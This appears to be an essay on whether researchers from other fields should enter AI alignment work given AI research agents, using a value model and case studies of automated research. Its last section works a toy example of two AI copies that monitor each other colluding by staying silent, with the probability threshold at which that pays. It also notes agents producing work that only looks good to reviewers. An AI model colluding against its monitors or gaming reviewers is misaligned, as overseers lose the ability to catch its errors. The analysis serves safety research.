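Economists and neuroscientists may gain more from AI tools than mathematicians do. In the pilot experiment, Astra misread missing data. An economist who works with surveys would ask why 22% of the answers were missing and whether the missing ones differed from the rest. A neuroscientist would suspect the recording equipment before claiming a discovery about the brain. They can ask these questions without ever having trained a neural network, and agents can do most of the programming that used to keep such people out of experimental work. They would still miss errors specific to neural networks, such as a model having been trained on the test questions. The pilot is only one example, so it can't show how common each kind of error is.

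AI tools let the philosopher run experiments she could not have run at all without them, but she is the least prepared of the four to notice when one has gone wrong. Writing down in advance which results would make her give up her claim should help even more with an AI agent than with a human partner, because models that misjudge what their users want need precise instructions. She could then ask an economist to look at the data.

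### The two recruits again

AI tools shorten ramp-up for both recruits in the value model, but they save far more time for B, the philosopher, whose ramp-up takes three years, than for A, the engineer, whose ramp-up takes only six months. If the mean time left is three years, eliminating A's ramp-up would raise A's value from 2.54 units to 3. Cutting B's ramp-up to one year would nearly double her value.

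Improving AI works against this. Some of what B produces while learning is now worth little because a mentor could get it from an agent, so it takes longer for her contributions to outweigh the help she needs. If she delegates everything and never learns to judge the results, her ramp-up may never end. In the model, that is a chance of failure rather than a longer r. If the commenter's one half applied equally to A and B, it would halve the value of both and leave their ranking unchanged. It counts against philosophers in particular only if they are more likely than engineers to fall below the threshold, which is plausible for experimental work but much less so for conceptual work.

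AI also widens the differences in p between people. It raises the yearly output of anyone who can direct several agents and recognise a bad result, and lowers the value of anyone who does by hand what the agents do. A's job was mostly to run experiments, so A's p will fall unless A starts directing agents, which a good engineer could do quickly. B's p depends on how much of her judgement carries over, and nobody has measured that.

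The progress that improves the tools also brings the horizon, T, closer. Suppose it halves both B's ramp-up and the mean horizon. Her chance of finishing in time stays the same, but she has half as long to work afterwards, so her value falls from 1.66 to 0.83. A's value also halves, from 2.54 to 1.27. Better tools improve the case for B only if they shorten her training by a larger factor than progress shortens the horizon, or raise her output enough to make up for the loss.

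T may also differ between kinds of work. If AI takes over standard experiments after an average of 1.5 years and the choice of questions after an average of three, A is worth 1.07 and B, with a one-year ramp-up, is worth 3.22. A mathematician might match B's yearly output and need only six months to get started, but if AI makes such proofs unnecessary after an average of one year, the mathematician is worth 0.91, less than A or B.

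## Whether unfinished research keeps its value when AI takes over

The formula gives B no credit for work she hasn't finished by the horizon. That makes sense if only people can finish it. But AI systems might become good researchers while there is still time to act on their results, and someone could then give them B's notes and ask them to continue.

Nesov (2025) argues in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that partial progress on a slow subject is still valuable, because people can direct AIs doing research only towards work that somebody has already made clear enough to state and judge. Such progress gives people more research to ask for, even if they would have needed decades to finish it themselves. Without it, they have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what is worth doing. Nesov has in mind decision theory and agent foundations, the mathematical study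 of goal-directed systems, and says the argument holds even for someone who gives long timelines almost no weight.

On this argument, an entrant doesn't have to reach full productivity before the horizon, but she does have to state a problem, or a test that any solution must pass, well enough for someone else to work on it. The argument also depends on there being enough time between the arrival of capable AI researchers and the point at which nothing can change the outcome, and her notes are probably worthless if that gap lasts two weeks.

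### Who would give the AI her problem

In the discussion of Nesov's post, Nikola Jurkovic objected that AI systems doing research will pursue a direction only if the people in charge of them choose it or let the AI choose. If a laboratory's leaders don't respect a line of work, they are unlikely to give it computing power. Jurkovic concluded that researchers should put much of their effort into building credibility and a widely accepted account of how their work would help. They should also position themselves to supervise AI agents, since companies may briefly be eager to hire experts for this and will prefer people they know or whose credentials they recognise. That preference would put an economist known only to other economists at a disadvantage.

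John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, thought Jurkovic was wrong about who the decision-makers would be. He argued that no company keeps its best models private for long, so outside researchers can direct a public model themselves and need the skill to do it well. Lucas Teixeira, then research director at PIBBSS, answered that companies will keep most of their computing power for their own research once AI can do it. Thane Ruthenis added that companies might stop selling their best models, for instance if the models become too useful for cyberattacks. He also said that when progress is fast, a model 90 days behind the best could be far weaker.

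I would expect both sides to be right about different kinds of work.

A proof needs little computing power, so a theorist with an AI subscription can make a lot of progress alone. Developing a new training method requires large experiments, so it depends much more on the laboratory's leaders.

### What AI systems have finished so far

The best test case comes from Wentworth's own research, which asks when different minds, such as a person's and an AI's, will form the same concepts. For example, a coin might carry a label that gives its exact bias. Someone tosses it 200 times and counts the heads, then does the same again. Anyone who has read the label learns nothing more about the second count from the first, and either count alone is enough to estimate the bias on the label. Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell call a summary like this label a natural latent. The label is a "stochastic"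 one, because the counts leave some doubt about the exact bias. Whether the coin favours heads or tails is close to a "deterministic" one, because either count is usually enough to tell.

In April 2025, *$500 Bounty Problem* offered a prize for settling whether an approximate stochastic natural latent always comes with a deterministic one that is nearly as good. That August, Wentworth and Lorell thought they had a proof, and in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* they expected nearly all their later work on the subject to build on it. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood then found that an important step was invalid. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* describes further failed attempts and suggests that an automated theorem prover might solve the problem "in the next year or two".

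A working proof took about a year. Lorell (2026), in *Redux*, reports spending roughly a month trying ways to use leading language models, which led to a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The proof shows that the deterministic latent's error is at most 1,771 times the stochastic one's. The failed proof had given a factor of nine. Readers then used models such as Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 to reduce the factor to 698, 517, 96, and finally below 7. Another result shows that the factor must be more than 2.

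This is good evidence for Nesov's view, and for Wentworth's view that outsiders can direct the models themselves. People had stated a problem precisely and failed to solve it, and their failure mattered little once better tools arrived. But it was one theorem within a research programme, and people had already chosen the definitions. One reader who worked on it doubted that it mattered much to the rest of the programme. Lorell also declined to write the proof in prose because it was too ugly, so for now it establishes the result but gives little insight.

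A similar case shows how much the person directing the AI can matter. *Even more on AI and math* is a computer scientist's account of a problem first posted in 2015. The author made only partial progress with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. A colleague then solved the problem with the same model on the first try, after suggesting which of the two likely answers it should try to prove. The proof ran to more than seven pages and was so hard to follow that writing a new one seemed easier to the author. The new proof took two pages and established slightly more. The problem had kept its value for a decade, but it took someone with years of related work to make the AI's answer understandable.

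The evidence from experimental research is more mixed. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes nine Claude agents that worked on training a strong model with feedback from a weaker one, a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than the weaker one, and 1 means it does as well as it possibly could. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in a week. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days, but their best method gave no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on a production model.

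Each agent started from a different, deliberately vague hint, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight. Without these hints, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and scored a little under three times the human result. A few words of human direction therefore helped a good deal, but prescribing a detailed workflow badly hurt the agents' progress.

In a later study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner found no benefit from human research directions. They had agents search for training methods to reduce ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy, and collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in technical AI safety. On all seven problems for which people proposed ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human one, although the people could not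 revise their ideas after seeing results. Chen and colleagues then compared 30 runs that started from a human idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the two sets did about equally well.

If that result holds for theory, an entrant's half-finished idea adds nothing. But both sets of agents began with a survey of existing research, and in a separate test on sycophancy, removing the survey cut the share of the problem that the agents fixed from 29.4% to 20.7%. With a single run in each condition, this is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that agents benefit from existing research and that one more suggestion matters little where there is already a lot of it. Decision theory for AI systems has a much smaller literature than sycophancy. People had also built the benchmarks used to measure the agents' success, and an entrant in a neglected subject may have to supply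 those too.

### Whether anyone could trust the answer

A commenter called Haiku objected to Nesov's argument, saying that the AI people want to use for the research is itself misaligned. This matters less for a theorem in Lean, because the computer checks the proof whatever the AI's motives, though someone still has to check that the theorem is the intended one. In the natural latents case, a reader had independently written a formal version of the conjecture before Lorell's post appeared, and the new proof also covered that version.

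Most conceptual work can't be checked with a tool like Lean. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, expects people to be reasonably good at evaluating empirical alignment research, because it resembles ordinary science. Conceptual research is harder to evaluate, because the main method is for people to think about it. This is a problem for Nesov's argument, which is meant mainly for conceptual subjects.

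This can go wrong even if the AI is not plotting anything. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that when people reward agents for work that looks good, the remaining mistakes will be those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Several agents built on the same model may also make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people. Early experience is consistent with these concerns. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, which describes three projects at the organisation Arcadia Impact, reports that researchers who read the agents' logs often formed wrong impressions, and that the agents often misunderstood the spirit of the task.

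Charbel-Raphaël, another commenter, worried that current work on agent foundations could be fundamentally mistaken, and that giving it to future AI researchers could then entrench the mistake. The runs that Chen and colleagues started from human ideas are mildly reassuring, since poor ideas did not noticeably hold the agents back. However, those agents were allowed to drop an idea after a fair try, and they could use a score to decide when to do so. To get the same protection, a theorist has to write down what would show that the theory is wrong.

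### The cost in nearer-term work

Charbel-Raphaël mainly objected that an hour spent on deep theory is an hour not spent on monitoring current models or on policy, and that short timelines probably make long-term research about ten times less useful. At a tenth of B's 1.5 units, a year of unfinished theory would be worth 0.15 units, which A produces in about eight weeks. The tenfold figure is a guess, but Nesov's post gives no figure, so unfinished work could keep some value and still not be worth the time.

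The objection is strongest for people who could do either kind of work. An interpretability researcher who switches to decision theory immediately gives up useful experiments. A decision theorist who isn't fluent in machine learning would need a year or more of study before they could run such experiments, so they give up less by staying in decision theory. But the money and mentoring they use could still go to someone else.

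*Why I funded PIBBSS* (2024) explains why Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, gave $25,000 to PIBBSS, a fellowship for researchers from other fields. Kidd thought MATS had the better overall mix of research, about half basic and half applied, but that PIBBSS supported basic research that other institutions neglected. Kidd thought some of this research was unlikely to succeed but might be critical if AI systems just good enough to take over alignment research turn out not to work, if AI abilities grow much more suddenly than Kidd expected, or if there is more time before AGI.

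Nesov's case for slow theory depends on AIs being able to finish it, whereas Kidd's first scenario applies when they can't. Neither covers the case where time is short and AIs are bad at theory, so nobody finishes the work. Kidd also wrote that training Connectors, the people who start new agendas, ideally takes 12 to 24 months, which is a problem if there is that little time left.

Nora Ammann, who co-founded PIBBSS, replied that she was not entirely happy with its research output after its first two years. She had seen many intriguing theories come to nothing because researchers never had to make them concrete by applying them to real systems. She wanted PIBBSS to develop raw ideas until they had some evidence behind them and other researchers could see their merit for themselves. An idea at that stage is also much easier to give to an AI.

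The Alignment Research Center is pursuing theoretical research in 2026 for a related reason. In *Returning to ARC*, its new executive director estimates a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman. People might then have months or years to find another approach, but if AI's conceptual work were still "slop", it would be hard to start ambitious projects that nobody had already systematised. The director gives the centre about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. While trying to finish its agenda, the centre is also preparing to hand it over by hiring someone to automate as much of its work as possible.

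### A decision theorist with 18 months

Suppose a decision theorist expects to have 18 months and wants to work on collusion between copies of an AI system. A company has two copies check each other's work, and each has made a mistake that the other can see. Reporting the mistake earns a copy 1 point and costs the other 3. A copy gains a point by reporting whatever the other does, so standard game theory predicts that both will report and get −2 each. If both stayed silent, each would get 0.

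A copy might reason that the other is running the same program and will probably make the same choice. If p is the probability that their choices match, then

expected score from reporting = 1 − 3p

expected score from silence = −3 × (1 − p)

Silence is better whenever p is above two-thirds, so the copies could collude without exchanging messages. In this toy case, the company can prevent that by making the penalty no larger than the reward. The difficult question is whether a copy should treat its own choice as evidence about the other's, especially when the two have seen different files. Decision theorists have argued about versions of that question for more than fifty years, and recruiting one more will not settle it by mid-2028.

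He could still leave something useful behind. He might spend six months learning how companies train and monitor their models and what other researchers have tried, then three months stating the problem. He could spend another three writing test cases whose answers he is confident about, starting with the two-thirds threshold, and making a prediction about real models. For instance, if models reason this way, they should report each other more often when told that the other copy is a different version. If their behaviour never depends on how similar they are, the problem may not matter for those models, and whoever takes over his work should know that.

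He should use the last six months to practise handing his work over to AI. If a current model produces an obviously silly theory that passes all his tests, the tests are missing something, and it is much better to discover that while he is there to fix them. Africa (2026) argues in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* that people are still needed for this work, because AI can suggest ways to make a vague concern precise but cannot yet judge whether they capture the right concern. In March, Africa thought this was unlikely to change within 18 months.

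This plan gives him something to hand over after one year. If the horizon is 18 months away on average, with the same chance of arriving each month, he has a 51% chance of getting that far. Someone who needed three years would have a 14% chance. Suppose a correct theory would be worth 20 units, there is a 50% chance that someone puts a capable AI to work on it in time, and his statement and tests raise the AI's chance of success from 20% to 40%. His work on this problem is then worth 0.51 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 20, or about 1.0 unit, close to the engineer's 1.07 for the same mean horizon.

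The rise from 20% to 40% is the most doubtful estimate. If the AI would have found the right problem and the right tests without him, he has contributed nothing, however good his notes are. If he has misunderstood the problem and lowers the AI's chance to 10%, he has done about half a unit of harm. Before he leaves his job, he could spend a weekend asking a current model to state the problem and propose tests on its own, and see how much he has to correct.
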